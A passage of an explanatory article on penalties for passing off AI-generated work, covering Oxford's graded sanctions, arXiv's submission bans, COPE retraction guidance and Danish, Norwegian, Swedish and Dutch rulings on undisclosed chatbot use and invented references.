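# Penalties for Passing Off AI-Generated Work: Degree Revocation, Publishing Bans and Exclusion from Art Markets

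## Passing off, and the penalties available

Passing off means presenting work as one's own when another person or a tool produced it. A student hands in an essay that a friend wrote. A novelist delivers chapters drafted by a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT that composes text on request. An illustrator sells the output of an image generator as a hand-made painting. Universities, journals, publishers and art fairs had ways of dealing with such conduct long before language models existed, and since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 they have turned the same measures on people who kept quiet about using one. (Lawyers in Britain and some other countries also use "passing off" for a trader who sells goods as if they came from a rival. That is a separate matter.)

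### Neighbouring offences

Passing off overlaps with several other wrongs. The differences are easier to see in the case of a hypothetical student who has to write an essay on the Lisbon earthquake of 1755.

Plagiarism is the use of another person's words, ideas or images without credit, such as copying two paragraphs from a historian's book. It is narrower than passing off because it requires taking another person's material. Plagiarism also differs from copyright infringement. A writer who reprints the historian's whole chapter under his name and sells copies misleads nobody about who wrote it, but she infringes his copyright unless she has permission. She can also plagiarise a chronicle from 1760 without infringing copyright, because the copyright expired long ago.

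Forgery reverses the false attribution in passing off, because a forger puts someone else's name on her own work. She might write a letter, age the paper with tea and sell it as the work of an earthquake survivor.

If a student pays a friend £50 to write an essay and the friend is happy to go unnamed, that is ghostwriting, which *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) describes as the practice of not crediting a content creator in the publication. Plenty of ghostwriting deceives no one, because people who hear a minister's speech or read a footballer's memoir half expect a hired writer. But an examiner expects the student to have written the essay, which is why universities treat buying one as "contract cheating", a serious offence.

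Finally, she might write every word herself but invent a parish register with 400 burials in it. This is fabrication, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2024) defines as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". HHS polices the medical research it funds, and it defines research misconduct as a formal offence consisting of fabrication, falsification (manipulating materials or data) or plagiarism, excluding honest error. Language models often produce citations to sources that do not exist, so somebody who pastes in a model's text unread may pass off the prose and include fabricated references in the same paragraph.

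### Why a language model fits badly

Older plagiarism cases usually have an identifiable victim, such as the historian whose paragraphs a student copied. When a student gets her essay from a chatbot, there is often no such person. HHS defines plagiarism as the appropriation of "another person's ideas, processes, results, or words", and it kept that wording in its 2024 rule, nearly two years after ChatGPT appeared. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover text written by a model unless the model reproduced somebody's sentences.

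Other institutions have changed their definition of plagiarism. The University of Oxford's *Student Disciplinary Procedure (Academic Cases)* (2026) counts unacknowledged AI-generated material as plagiarism, and separately lists unauthorised use of AI as an example of cheating. Editing the output does not excuse the student.

Passing off AI-generated work harms the reader even when nobody's words were stolen. An examiner certifies a skill that the student may not have, and a publisher pays for writing that the author did not do. Readers of a scientific paper rely on its named authors to answer for what is in it. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) uses the term "authorial warrant" for this last point, that a responsible author has to be able to stand behind a claim, which a model can't do. If a model writes a paper and nobody checks it, nobody stands behind its claims.

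Ghostwriting is therefore the closest older practice, since a willing ghostwriter isn't wronged either. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* called the distinction between the two unclear. It also found that people did not feel they owned text a model had generated for them, yet declared themselves its authors. But institutions treat ghostwriting and AI use differently. Oxford puts all contract cheating in its most serious category, while it grades the use of AI by how much of the work it affects, how central the passages are and how strong the evidence of intent is. An Oxford student who pays a friend for part of an essay can therefore face a heavier starting penalty than one who gets the same part from a chatbot, though the examiner seems equally deceived in both cases.

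Undisclosed use, which is often much milder than passing off, means using a language model or image generator without saying so where a rule, contract or custom requires it. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) found roughly 66 papers carrying a trace of a model for every one that declared it. It does not present this as large-scale misconduct. The change in vocabulary was strongest among non-native speakers of English, and much of it probably came from help with grammar and style that journals already allow. An astronomer who has a chatbot correct the punctuation and forgets to declare it may have broken a rule, but has not passed off anyone's work. *When disclosure rules are not enough* summarises a 2026 proposal by Resnik and Hosseini to make disclosure compulsory only for "intentional and substantial" use, such as use that shapes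 the text directly or affects a study's conclusions. Universities and journals draw the line in different places.

### Who can impose what

Oxford's procedure, in force since 1 September 2026, is a good specimen of how a university scales its response. At the bottom is "poor academic practice", for instance using AI without permission to format a reference list, with no sign of seeking an advantage. The examiners can take off up to 10% of the marks and no disciplinary case follows. Above that come four categories of misconduct:

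- Where unacknowledged AI text affects less than about 20% of the work, the student can expect a lower mark, or a zero with a chance to resubmit.
- Up to about 40%, the usual result is a zero, and Oxford may cap the mark for the resubmission.
- Up to about 60%, the student may also drop a class of degree.
- Beyond 60%, the possible penalties include failure with no second attempt, expulsion and a recommendation to remove the degree.

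These figures are only starting points. A short passage counts for more than its length suggests if it contains the whole argument, and evidence that the student wanted an unfair advantage can move a case higher on the scale.

A single Proctor, one of the senior officers who oversee examinations, can decide a less serious case if the student agrees. A panel of three hears more serious cases. The panel cannot revoke a degree, but it can recommend that the university's Council do so. The student then has two weeks to appeal, but only on the grounds of an unfair procedure, missing reasons, an unreasonable decision or new evidence. After that, the student can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales, which operates under the Higher Education Act 2004.

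A journal can retract a paper, which means publishing a notice that readers should no longer rely on it, and can refuse the author's next one, but it has no say over anyone's degree or job. It needs no statute to refuse a paper, since an outlet is generally free to choose what it publishes. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn papers, reported that a Romanian medical journal banned one researcher for life after four retractions. 404 Media reported that in May 2026 arXiv, the server where physicists and computer scientists post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a model's output without checking it. After that year, arXiv will take their papers only once a peer-reviewed outlet has accepted them. arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as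 citations to papers that do not exist. The ban therefore targets authors who fail to check a model's output, not those who use a model carefully without disclosing it.

These are submission bans, in which one outlet refuses a person's work. Blacklisting is exclusion by several outlets or buyers acting on a shared list or shared information, though people in publishing use the word more loosely. One publisher threatened to "blacklist" some authors from all of its journals, about 25 in total, after they withdrew an accepted paper to try for a more prestigious journal. The publisher asked the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an advisory body for editors, about the threat. COPE advised against blacklisting and recommended education over punishment, and the publisher gave up its formal list. However, COPE (2024) noted that an industry working group was exploring watchlists, shared between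 publishers, for serious integrity problems.

In the book trade, a publisher's power to penalise an author comes from their contract. The *Model Trade Book Contract*, a template from the Authors Guild, the American writers' organisation, has the author promise that the work is original. Breaking this warranty of originality can give the publisher grounds to cancel. The Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses* add that the author must disclose any AI-generated text and keep it to a minimal share, with a suggested limit of 5%. The Guild explained that the limit is meant to make clear that "original to the author" means the author, not AI, wrote the text. Publishers are free to ignore both models, so the outcome of a dispute depends on the contract the author signed.

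Employers decide whether to dismiss a researcher. In *Research Misconduct and Medical Journals* (2025), Bauchner, Steinbrook and Redberg, experienced editors at leading American medical journals, write that in their experience researchers rarely lose a post or tenure after misconduct findings that led to retractions. Their claim is based on recollection, not a count, but it is a reason not to assume that one penalty leads to the others.

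The table lists the penalties roughly from mild to severe. The order is approximate because the severity of a penalty depends on the person's position. A retraction may hardly affect a retired professor but could ruin a doctoral student's career.

| Penalty | Who imposes it | Source of the power | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower or zero mark | Examiners, or a disciplinary officer or panel | University rules | Internal appeal; in England and Wales, then the OIA |
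| Suspension or expulsion | University disciplinary panel | University rules, often with a statute behind them | Internal appeal, then an outside adjudicator or court |
| Degree revocation | Usually the governing body, after a panel's finding | The statute or charter under which the university awards degrees, and its own rules | Internal appeal, then an outside adjudicator or court |
| Retraction | Journal editor or publisher | Journal policy, often following COPE's guidance | Complaint to the journal or publisher |
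| Submission ban | One journal, server, fair or shop | Refusal to deal | Up to the outlet; arXiv allows appeals |
| Funding restrictions | Public funder, such as HHS | Statute and regulation | At HHS, an administrative law judge, then the courts |
| Dismissal | Employer | Employment contract and staff rules | Internal appeal, then a tribunal or court, depending on the country |
| Cancelled contract | Publisher, gallery or client | Breach of contract, often of the warranty of originality | No appeal as such; the author or artist can sue |
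| Blacklisting | Several outlets or buyers together | Refusal to deal, on shared information | Often no formal route |

### Correcting a record and punishing a person

Retraction and degree revocation withdraw a public statement that has turned out to be false, while bans and dismissals limit a person's future opportunities. The two kinds of penalty often come together and may feel the same to the person penalized, but they need different justifications.

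COPE has told editors that the main purpose of retraction is to correct the literature "rather than to punish the authors". Editors may retract a paper over an honest mistake, so a retraction does not prove guilt. In its 2025 revision, which Retraction Watch described in *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE lists undisclosed involvement of AI as a form of misrepresentation that warrants retraction. It also tells editors not to delay a retraction while a university investigates, which makes sense if the editor judges only the paper and leaves the author to the employer. Bauchner and colleagues report a similar recommendation from a group of editors and university integrity officers, who wanted to separate the question of whether data are sound from that of who is to blame. Retraction for undisclosed AI use fits this purpose slightly less well,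 because if a model wrote the prose but the findings are correct, the retraction corrects the record of who did the work but also withdraws sound results.

The reasoning for degrees is similar. The Supreme Court of Texas, in *University of Texas at Austin President Jay Hartzell, et al. v. S.O.*, decided in March 2023, described a degree as a "continuing certification" that the graduate met the university's requirements. A university that revokes a degree is declaring that the graduate never earned it, so it can act years later. In one of the two disputes before the court, the university had awarded the doctorate in 2008 and first decided to revoke it in 2014. The universities did not claim any power to revoke a degree for something a graduate does after leaving, because later conduct cannot make the original certificate false. Texas State University's rules also allow revocation for "mistake",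 which does not require misconduct.

Universities don't apply this reasoning consistently. The University of Texas lists revocation among its disciplinary sanctions, and Oxford lists removal of a degree alongside fines and expulsion. The Texas judges saw timing as the only difference between expelling a student and revoking a graduate's degree for the same misconduct. They also accepted that revocation harms a graduate's reputation and career enough to require due process, meaning notice and a fair chance to answer. A dissenting opinion treated the degree as the graduate's property, and on that view revocation looks much more like confiscation.

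Official labels don't settle whether a measure is a penalty either. HHS describes all its measures as "remedial" in purpose, yet they include reprimands, supervision and exclusion from advisory roles as well as correcting or retracting papers. When choosing among them, HHS considers the researcher's own conduct, such as whether they acted knowingly, had done it before and accepted responsibility.

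A more useful test is whether the measure would still make sense if the person were blameless. An editor should still retract an unreliable paper, and a university may still withdraw a degree that it awarded by mistake, but a ban or a dismissal would lose most of its point. Thomas Dietterich of arXiv justified the new penalty by saying that unchecked output means "we can't trust anything in the paper". That is enough reason to reject the paper, but banning its authors for a year requires a further argument about what they did or are likely to do next.

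## When undisclosed use of a language model counts as misconduct

Many definitions of research misconduct are older than ChatGPT. Denmark's Research Misconduct Act, passed in 2017, does not mention artificial intelligence. A board that wants to act against someone for not disclosing chatbot use has to do so under an existing offence, and what it must prove depends on which offence it chooses.

Suppose a biologist has a chatbot write the introduction to her paper and tells nobody. She may have committed plagiarism if the text follows another scientist's published argument step by step, or fabrication if it cites articles that do not exist. If every sentence is accurate and original, the only complaint is that she misled people about who wrote it, which some research misconduct laws do not cover.

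### The legal wording

The US rule that HHS revised in 2024 covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism "in proposing, performing, or reviewing research, or in reporting research results". The conduct must also depart significantly from accepted practice in the field, and the researcher must have acted "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly". Recklessness means indifference "to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". A researcher who knows that chatbots invent references, but pastes in a chatbot's references without checking them, seems indifferent to such a risk. Fewer people each year can honestly say they had never heard of the problem, but those who can have a better defence.

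Danish law defines fabrication as "undisclosed construction of data or substitution with fictitious data", as translated in *When does an AI error become research misconduct?*, an article in the University of Copenhagen's independent newspaper, University Post. The government's bill, *Forslag til Lov om videnskabelig uredelighed m.v* (Folketingstidende, 2017), defines plagiarism as taking other people's ideas, processes, results, text or distinctive concepts without proper credit.

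Denmark applies two further tests. The researcher must have acted with intent or gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. The bill also excludes cases that had only minor significance for the planning, conduct or reporting of the research. A case that fails either test may still be "questionable research practice", a lesser category that universities handle themselves.

### Plagiarism from a source the user never saw

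Denmark's definition of plagiarism, like the US one, covers only the use of another person's work, so a paragraph that a language model wrote can be plagiarism only if the model took the content from someone else.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 research documents that language models had generated, ideas included. Earlier studies had instead asked experts to rate such documents for novelty. The experts judged 24% of the documents to be either paraphrases, with methods that matched an earlier paper's point for point, or substantial borrowings. Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the earlier papers' authors. The documents did not acknowledge their sources, and automated plagiarism detectors were poor at catching the copied ideas.

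The 24% isn't a reliable estimate of the rate for ordinary AI-assisted papers, because the sample was only fifty documents and a model has more opportunity to copy someone's method when it invents a whole project than when it edits an introduction. The result does show that a user can end up with another scientist's idea under her own name without ever having seen the original.

When a researcher submits chatbot text that copies earlier work, the earlier author loses the credit whether or not the researcher knew about the copying. The US definition of plagiarism covers "ideas" and "processes" as well as words, so a copied method can count even if no sentence matches. Fault is harder to establish. The Danish Board on Research Misconduct (Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed), a national body of academics chaired by a High Court judge, usually infers it from the copying itself. According to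 its annual report, *Årsberetning 2025* (2026), the Board decided in March 2025 that the number, nature and extent of nine copied passages in a doctoral thesis showed at least gross negligence. That inference makes sense when an author had the source open in front of her, but when a chatbot produced the passages, they are very little evidence of what the user knew.

A tribunal would have to ask what she did to check. If she ran the text through a plagiarism detector and it found nothing, gross negligence seems hard to prove. But the Board has also observed that chatbots are trained on large amounts of data and so build on other people's work. A researcher who takes an entire research idea from a chatbot without searching the literature would struggle to argue that the overlap was bad luck.

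### Concealing the help

A person can be accused of unauthorised help or false authorship even if no third party was wronged. COPE's 2023 position statement on authorship and AI tools rules out listing a model as an author, because a model cannot take responsibility for the work. Authors must disclose which tool they used and how, and they remain "fully responsible for the content of their manuscript", including whatever the tool produced. COPE only advises journals, so breaking its guidance gives an editor grounds to act but does not amount to research misconduct in law.

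Denmark's national code of conduct for research, updated in January 2026, states that AI use in articles "should be disclosed in accordance with recognised national and international guidelines". The code isn't legally binding, but the 2017 bill defines questionable research practice partly by reference to it. If a Danish researcher conceals a chatbot's help in an otherwise sound paper, the case would therefore seem to belong before her own university's committee. The national Board could not call it misconduct unless it also found fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The US definition of misconduct is limited to the same three offences. Norway's Research Ethics Act also includes "other serious breaches" of recognised research ethics norms, which leaves room, at least in principle, to treat concealment alone as misconduct.

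Universities have more freedom with their students, because they write their own rules on cheating. Courts may still look closely at how a university applies those rules. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) reported that the Dutch Council of State cleared one student whose thesis contained AI hallucinations but not two others.

In September 2026, the president of Dartmouth College in the United States asked a committee of five to examine how the provost, Santiago Schnell, had used AI in his published writing, which came to at least 30 pieces since July 2025. The committee first checked his work against the rules of the outlets that had published it. Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) found that he had used AI to "meaningfully alter his writing" in breach of at least one publication's requirements,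 and that he had failed to disclose AI use in clear violation of a national newspaper's policy.

Such rules help only where an outlet has one. The committee also relied on Dartmouth's own standards, including its code of ethical conduct and its honour principle. It found that Schnell had fallen short of them and had not been forthcoming about his AI use. An evasive answer can thus become a separate ground for criticism, even if the original use was minor. The committee acknowledged limits to its evidence. It was not acting under Dartmouth's complaint procedures and recommended no disciplinary action, so its conclusions are formal findings about conduct rather than a disciplinary verdict.

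### Two Danish decisions on invented references

Boards have found fabrication the easiest offence to apply to the use of language models, because an invented reference is false whether a person or a model wrote it. Morten Rosenmeier, a law professor at Copenhagen, told University Post that a researcher who presents data invented by a model as genuine may be committing data fabrication. A finding of fabrication does not require proof that the researcher used AI.

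The Danish Board decided two such cases in 2025. The first concerned a grant application, which the 2017 bill expressly counts as a scientific product. Twenty partners had worked on it with an outside consultancy, and the introduction contained eight references that a generative AI tool had made up. The second concerned a manuscript by Hans Bonde, who had been a professor at the University of Copenhagen until January of that year. The Board publishes its decisions without names, but the newspaper Kristeligt Dagblad later identified him.

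| | Grant application | Bonde's manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Date of decision | 24 February 2025 | 9 May 2025 |
| Invented material | Eight references | Ten passages with references |
| Location | Introduction, for which the consultancy was responsible | Introduction |
| AI use disclosed? | No | No |
| Fabrication? | Yes | Yes |
| Fault | Neither intent nor gross negligence | At least gross negligence |
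| Materiality | The result did not depend on it | More than minor significance |
| Research misconduct? | No | Yes |

In both cases the Board held that producing and using fictitious references without disclosing it is fabrication, and it called false answers from AI tools a known problem. The results differed because the researchers behind the application had not written the introduction, had no duty to contribute to it, and had reviewed the whole application before submission, as their internal guidelines required. The Board did not consider it grossly negligent to miss eight bad references in a section that consultants had written.

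Bonde did not use a consultancy to prepare the text. One of his references was to a non-existent work by "John Doe", the English placeholder for an unknown person. The journal's editor spotted the errors and Bonde withdrew the manuscript. He told the Board that he regretted what had happened and had made a mistake under personal pressure and stress. The Board replied that it generally gives such circumstances no weight when assessing fault. In the March plagiarism case, it likewise disregarded the author's account of the circumstances of their doctoral studies.

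To decide whether the fabrications were material, the Board considered their number, their nature and their significance for the scientific message. It noted that an introduction influences the design of the research, and concluded that the fabrications were not "entirely peripheral", a phrase from the Act's preparatory works.

Misconduct findings are uncommon. The Board made 11 decisions in 2025 and found misconduct in two, Bonde's case and the March plagiarism case. Under the bill, the Board cannot dismiss or fine anyone. It can recommend that the researcher withdraw the work, and it can inform the employer, publisher and funders, so the consequences for the researcher depend largely on how they respond.

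### The attempt to reopen Bonde's case

Bonde accepts that he made a mistake but denies that it was research misconduct. He asked the Board to reconsider in September 2025, and it refused in November because he had offered nothing new. His lawyer, Jonas Christoffersen, has since filed a second request, which University Post's *Embattled Hans Bonde seeks to reopen landmark AI ruling* (2026) describes in detail. The request also contains no new facts, but relies on a 36-page legal opinion by Rasmus Grønved Nielsen, a Copenhagen law professor, who concludes that the decision is invalid. Nielsen worked unpaid, as does Christoffersen. The Board has confirmed that it received the request.

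The most far-reaching argument concerns the word "data", which Nielsen reads as the material a researcher is studying, such as measurements or historical sources. On that reading, the works cited in an introduction are background literature, and inventing them cannot be fabrication under the Act. Thomas Riis, another law professor at Copenhagen, who chaired the university's committee on questionable research practice for several years, disagrees. He points out that the preparatory works call for a broad reading of "data" that covers all undisclosed construction.

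Riis seems to have the stronger argument. The narrow reading also produces odd results. An invented article would be fabricated data in a systematic review, where published studies are the object of study, but not in the introduction to a laboratory paper. But if almost any invented detail counts as data, as the broad reading implies, distinguishing misconduct from sloppiness depends almost entirely on the other two tests. The US definition leaves the same question open, since it refers to "data or results" and an introductory citation is not obviously either.

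Christoffersen also disputes the finding of gross negligence. According to the Board's decision, statements from a doctor and a psychologist documented Bonde's personal circumstances. Christoffersen argues that the Board could not judge how negligent Bonde was without considering his condition. The Board decided the case in writing, without hearing Bonde in person. Christoffersen does not claim that Bonde wasn't responsible for his actions. The Board did mention the specific circumstances and said they made no difference, so the dispute is over whether it assessed his case individually or applied a general rule. The Board also counted Bonde's long experience against him, and Christoffersen doubts that this can be decisive.

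Christoffersen says that nonsense as obvious as John Doe would never have got through peer review, so it could not have affected published research. But the more obvious an error is, the worse it looks for an author to have missed it. When University Post put this to him, Christoffersen agreed that it was "precisely why the mistake was so stupid". Riis rejects the idea that an absurd hallucination excuses the researcher.

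The decision looks most vulnerable on materiality. The manuscript was an English adaptation of an article Bonde had already published in Danish. If the invented passages were new to the English version, they cannot have influenced the design of the finished study, which weakens one of the Board's stated reasons. According to the legal opinion, the passages also changed neither the analysis nor the conclusions, and no journal published them. The Board could answer that the Act also protects the reporting of research, and that citing ten invented sources misrepresents what earlier scholars have found.

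On 15 December 2025, seven months after the Bonde decision, the Board ruled on a doctoral thesis with 38 plagiarised passages. It considered the author at least grossly negligent but found no misconduct, because most of the passages were in a background chapter and none were in the parts that contained the author's own analysis. In the March case, nine passages were enough for a finding of misconduct because some were in analysis and reflection. The Board evidently gives more weight to where plagiarised passages appear than to how many there are, and an introduction is more like a background chapter than an analysis.

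Christoffersen thinks that plagiarism is, if anything, worse than what Bonde did, but there is a reasonable case for the opposite view. A copied background paragraph deprives someone of credit but may be accurate, whereas an invented source leaves the reader unable to check the claim attached to it. That could justify treating the two offences differently even when they occur in the same part of a text, but the summaries in the Board's annual report do not state such a distinction. If the Board refuses again, Bonde can go to court. Nielsen predicts that he would win, while Christoffersen is more cautious.

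### The opposite result in Norway

Norway's national commission on research misconduct, Granskingsutvalget, reached a milder conclusion in 2026 about two articles in health and social care. They contained six references to works that do not exist, most of them in the introductions. The authors under investigation were a doctoral candidate and the supervising professor. Their faculty considered the breach borderline between serious and less serious, and settled on less serious. The institution's research ethics committee then found both guilty of misconduct. It added that the false references were worse because they named real researchers, which tied innocent people to the affair.

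Both authors appealed. In Granskingsutvalget's *Om mulig vitenskapelig uredelighet i forbindelse med fiktive referanser (sak 2026/6)* (2026), the supervisor argued that academics do not normally check their co-authors' references, and said the institution's own pro-rector for research had admitted never doing so. In Granskingsutvalget's *Om mulig vitenskapelig uredelighet i forbindelse med fiktive referanser (sak 2026/7)* (2026), the candidate blamed the errors on mess, carelessness and a failing memory, and denied using AI. The ethics committee had thought AI clearly the most probable explanation, but considered it unnecessary to settle the point because it believed errors on that scale went beyond ordinary negligence with or without AI.

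The commission overturned both findings. It held that the authors had breached research ethics norms, but not seriously, and that neither had committed misconduct. It recommended corrected versions of the articles instead of a retraction.

This is hard to reconcile with Bonde's case. Norwegian law has the same fault test, intent or gross negligence, and its preparatory works describe fabrication more broadly than the Danish Act does, as making up "data, descriptions, information and results". Unlike Bonde's manuscript, the Norwegian articles had reached readers. Some facts do support treating the cases differently. The Norwegian case involved six invented references, while Bonde's involved ten inventions, including passages of text. For four of the six Norwegian references, the authors could name a real article they said they had meant to cite. Even so, a researcher with half a dozen false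 references in an introduction can't predict from the statutes alone whether a Nordic board will call it misconduct. Riis doesn't expect the rules to become more precise, and thinks the boundary will emerge from decisions over time, as it has for plagiarism.

### Documents outside the definition of research

Some conduct is never judged by these tests. Sweden's National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct (Npof) declined a case about an expert opinion that was partly AI-generated. A professor at Lund University was assessing Martin Karlberg, who works at Uppsala University's education department, for a docentship, a senior academic qualification. Universitetsläraren's *Expert opinion was partly AI-generated* reports that Karlberg noticed the opinion overstated how many articles he had published. Nine of the ten articles in the opinion's list of cited work were wrong.

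The professor, whom the magazine does not name, said they had experimented with AI to compare its output with their own work, and had attached the wrong appendix while under considerable stress. They maintained that the appendix played no part in the assessment. They later sent a revised report, then resigned from the task and gave up the fee. Karlberg reported the matter to Npof, which rejected it because it did not concern research. An assessment of a colleague's career may determine who gets promoted, but it reports no research results. In February 2025, in a case that did not involve AI, the Danish Board similarly refused to examine a researcher's written statement to a public authority because the statement was not a scientific product.

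Npof also dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor in responsible AI at Umeå University, over her book *The AI Paradox*. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reports allegations that the book contained hallucinated references and other signs of AI use. Dignum denied that the references were fabricated and said that she had made "ordinary editing mistakes". The difference between a fabricated reference and a mistaken one matters under all the definitions above, because a garbled reference to a real article sends readers to the wrong place without inventing a source.

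It was not obvious where else the expert opinion could be examined. Esbjörn Larsson, the dean responsible for the docentship, said the rules contain no clear procedure for such a case. The faculty began to revise its guidelines on AI. Karlberg thinks a review body would have been kinder to the professor, who could have accepted the consequences and moved on, whereas now the affair "will probably hang over them for years". The professor disagrees, arguing that such a body would end up examining every mistake anyone makes in a document at work.

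## How undisclosed use is proved

In June 2024 a Dutch examination board found that a group of students had cheated on two assignments. One of them took the matter to the Council of State, the country's highest court for disputes between students and universities. According to its ruling (2025), a plagiarism scan showed that the group's business case overlapped very heavily with another group's. An AI scan reported a high percentage of AI-generated content in their literature review, apart from one chapter. The board reprimanded the student and gave her a zero for the business case.

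A plagiarism checker compares an essay with published work and earlier student papers, as the American law firm Steptoe explains in its guidance for universities. It can show what a student copied and from where, so anyone who doubts the result can read the two texts side by side. A chatbot composes new text for each request, so the checker has no original to find. An AI detector instead looks for patterns, such as uniform sentence structure, and turns them into a score, without a source text to compare with the essay. In The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit*, plagiarism consultant Jonathan Bailey called detectors "black boxes" and contrasted them with traditional plagiarism analysis, which a person can check.

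The closest equivalent to the source text in a plagiarism case is the log of the student's conversation with the chatbot, but that log is usually in a private account. Without it, a university has to rely on indirect evidence.

### Invented references and leftover phrases

An invented reference is the easiest trace to check, because anyone with a library catalogue can show that the source does not exist. A research misconduct board may need only that to find fabrication, but a university that accuses a student of unauthorised AI use has to show how the false reference arose, and it can have other causes. In a case at the Dutch Open Universiteit, a student blamed EndNote, a program that stores and formats references, and confusion between successive versions of the thesis. A chatbot can also introduce errors into a real reference when a student asks it to put the list in alphabetical order.

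Leftover chatbot phrases are more direct evidence of AI use. If a paragraph begins "As an AI language model" or ends with an offer to make the tone more formal, somebody pasted in a chatbot's reply. Such phrases come closest to the "incontrovertible evidence" that arXiv requires before it bans anyone. They don't show how much the chatbot wrote, since the author may have asked it only to correct that paragraph's grammar. In a paper with several authors, they also don't show who pasted the reply. The absence of such phrases proves little, because a careful user deletes them.

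### How sure the decision-maker must be

The standard of proof is how sure a decision-maker must be before finding someone responsible. For research misconduct, HHS requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that misconduct is more likely than not. Dutch examination boards must meet the much stricter criminal standard, "beyond reasonable doubt".

In a decision of 6 March 2026, the examination appeals board of Maastricht University (2026) summarised the Council of State's case law on student fraud. The court regards penalties for fraud as remedial, because they are supposed to ensure that the student acquires the knowledge and professional habits that a degree certifies, but it requires the same certainty for them as for punishments. The examination board carries the burden of proof. It must gather the facts before deciding, give the student time to respond, and specify which rule the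 student broke and how. The heavier the consequences for the student, the more closely the court examines whether the penalty is proportionate.

### Three Dutch rulings from the summer of 2026

The Council of State applied this standard to three students accused over AI-generated errors in their references. It cleared one and ruled against two, as Cursor and Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* reported. Universities publish appeal decisions without names, but two of these match the court cases closely enough to provide background on them.

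The student who won was taking a master's in marketing at Groningen. His thesis listed sources that do not exist. He admitted this immediately and said he had asked ChatGPT to check and tidy his reference list at the end, and that it had garbled the entries. The examination board annulled his thesis results and excluded him from the thesis course for a year. He also lost any chance of graduating with distinction.

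The appeals board of the University of Groningen (2026) upheld all this in March. The examination board had argued that examiners also mark the reference list, that invented sources appeared in the main text too, sometimes as the only support for an argument, and that citing them gave the impression that the student had studied them. The appeals board noted that he had not contested the examples. It also compared drafts and found incorrect sources in a version from 2 June 2025, two weeks before the final one, so it did not believe that the errors began with last-minute tidying.

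In court, the dispute narrowed to three references in the main text that were missing from the bibliography. The university believed these were also invented. The judge searched for them himself, which is rare, because the court normally checks only whether a university has followed its rules. "After a simple search" he found a suitable academic source for all three, by the named author and from the right year. The student could also produce an earlier version of his bibliography without hallucinations. His explanation was therefore plausible, and the judge held that it should have prompted the university to run the same search. In the court's view, the examiner can give a lower mark for a mistake of this kind, but the examination board should not punish it.

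The university and the court drew opposite conclusions from the student's drafts. Drafts are good evidence of when something entered a text, which was what mattered here, but weaker evidence of who wrote it. A student can retype a chatbot's essay over several evenings and leave a natural-looking version history, while a block of 800 words that appears in one second may come from the student's own notes.

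The second student was taking a master's in media and business at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Her programme allowed AI only if students attached a statement listing what they had asked ChatGPT and what they had used from its answers, so that the examiner could still judge the students' own knowledge. She attached no statement to one assignment and an incomplete one to another. She had used ChatGPT to compile both bibliographies, and much of their content was fabricated. She said she had been short of time and that the main text was accurate. The court replied that a bibliography is a full part of the submitted work. It also saw an important difference between using AI to compile a bibliography and using it to reorganise one, as the Groningen student had done.

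Proof was hardly an issue in Rotterdam, because nobody disputed that she had used ChatGPT. The rule itself made the university's task easier. Where students must declare AI use, an examination board needs to establish only that there was some use and that the declaration is missing or incomplete. It doesn't have to work out what was going on in the student's head. (Whether the Groningen student was allowed to use AI on his bibliography at all was a question that the court did not take up.)

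The third student, who was studying European law at Maastricht, denied using AI. She had to write a short literature review every week, and according to Cursor the examination board thought she had used AI for three out of four. In what appears to be the same case, the appeals board of Maastricht University (2026) counted sources rather than reviews, and found that three of the four she used did not exist as cited. One reference combined the title of a real source with the year, journal and issue number of another.

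One student, who has dyslexia, argued that the university had not explained why it could not have caused the errors in her citations. The examination board accepted that dyslexia can make someone swap words and digits, but the appeals board thought it could not make someone attach a title to a journal that never published it. When the examiner asked her to show the sources as she had cited them, she couldn't. She lost all her results for a four-credit course, with no resit, and received a note on her file. She told the appeals board that she would have to repeat the course the following year and could no longer study abroad.

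In court she added that a poor internet connection had forced her to work from memory and incomplete notes, which she handed over. The judge checked the notes for the errors and did not find them. Cursor reports that the court had no conclusive evidence but considered fraud the best explanation.

The "best explanation" is not always true "beyond reasonable doubt", since the best of three poor explanations can still be doubtful. The appeals board wrote that the examination board had shown AI use "with high probability", yet concluded in the same paragraph that the fraud was beyond reasonable doubt. The ruling is easier to defend if one considers what doubt remained after the student's specific account was checked. If it was true, the errors would be in her notes, and they were not. The Groningen student's account could also be checked, and the three sources did turn out to exist, as it implied.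 But a student who writes from memory and keeps no notes has no such evidence to offer the judge, and it is not obvious that she should be worse off for it.

### Admitting the use and denying the deception

A confession establishes that someone used a model, but not whether they meant to deceive. It may also leave the extent of use unclear, since a student who admits to tidying references may have done more. In a Swedish case from 2023, the student and the university agreed on nearly all the facts but still litigated the case in two courts. SUHF's *Felaktiga AI-genererade citat* (2024), workshop material from the association of Swedish universities, reproduces the reasoning of both judgments with the names removed.

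In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT was released, a trainee teacher sat a take-home English exam that required three essays, each supported by quotations from literature. The student had the book at home for one essay and asked ChatGPT to find quotations for the other two. It made up three quotations. The university suspended the student for six weeks. Its disciplinary board accepted that there was too little evidence that ChatGPT had written anything else, but held that the student had handed over part of the work to a machine and must have known that this was not allowed.

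The administrative court overturned the suspension. Swedish law permits discipline against students who try to deceive an examiner "with prohibited aids or otherwise". Suspension is a serious intrusion, so the investigation must clearly show the offence, and courts also consider whether the student knew that the conduct was forbidden. The court then went through the possible deceptions:

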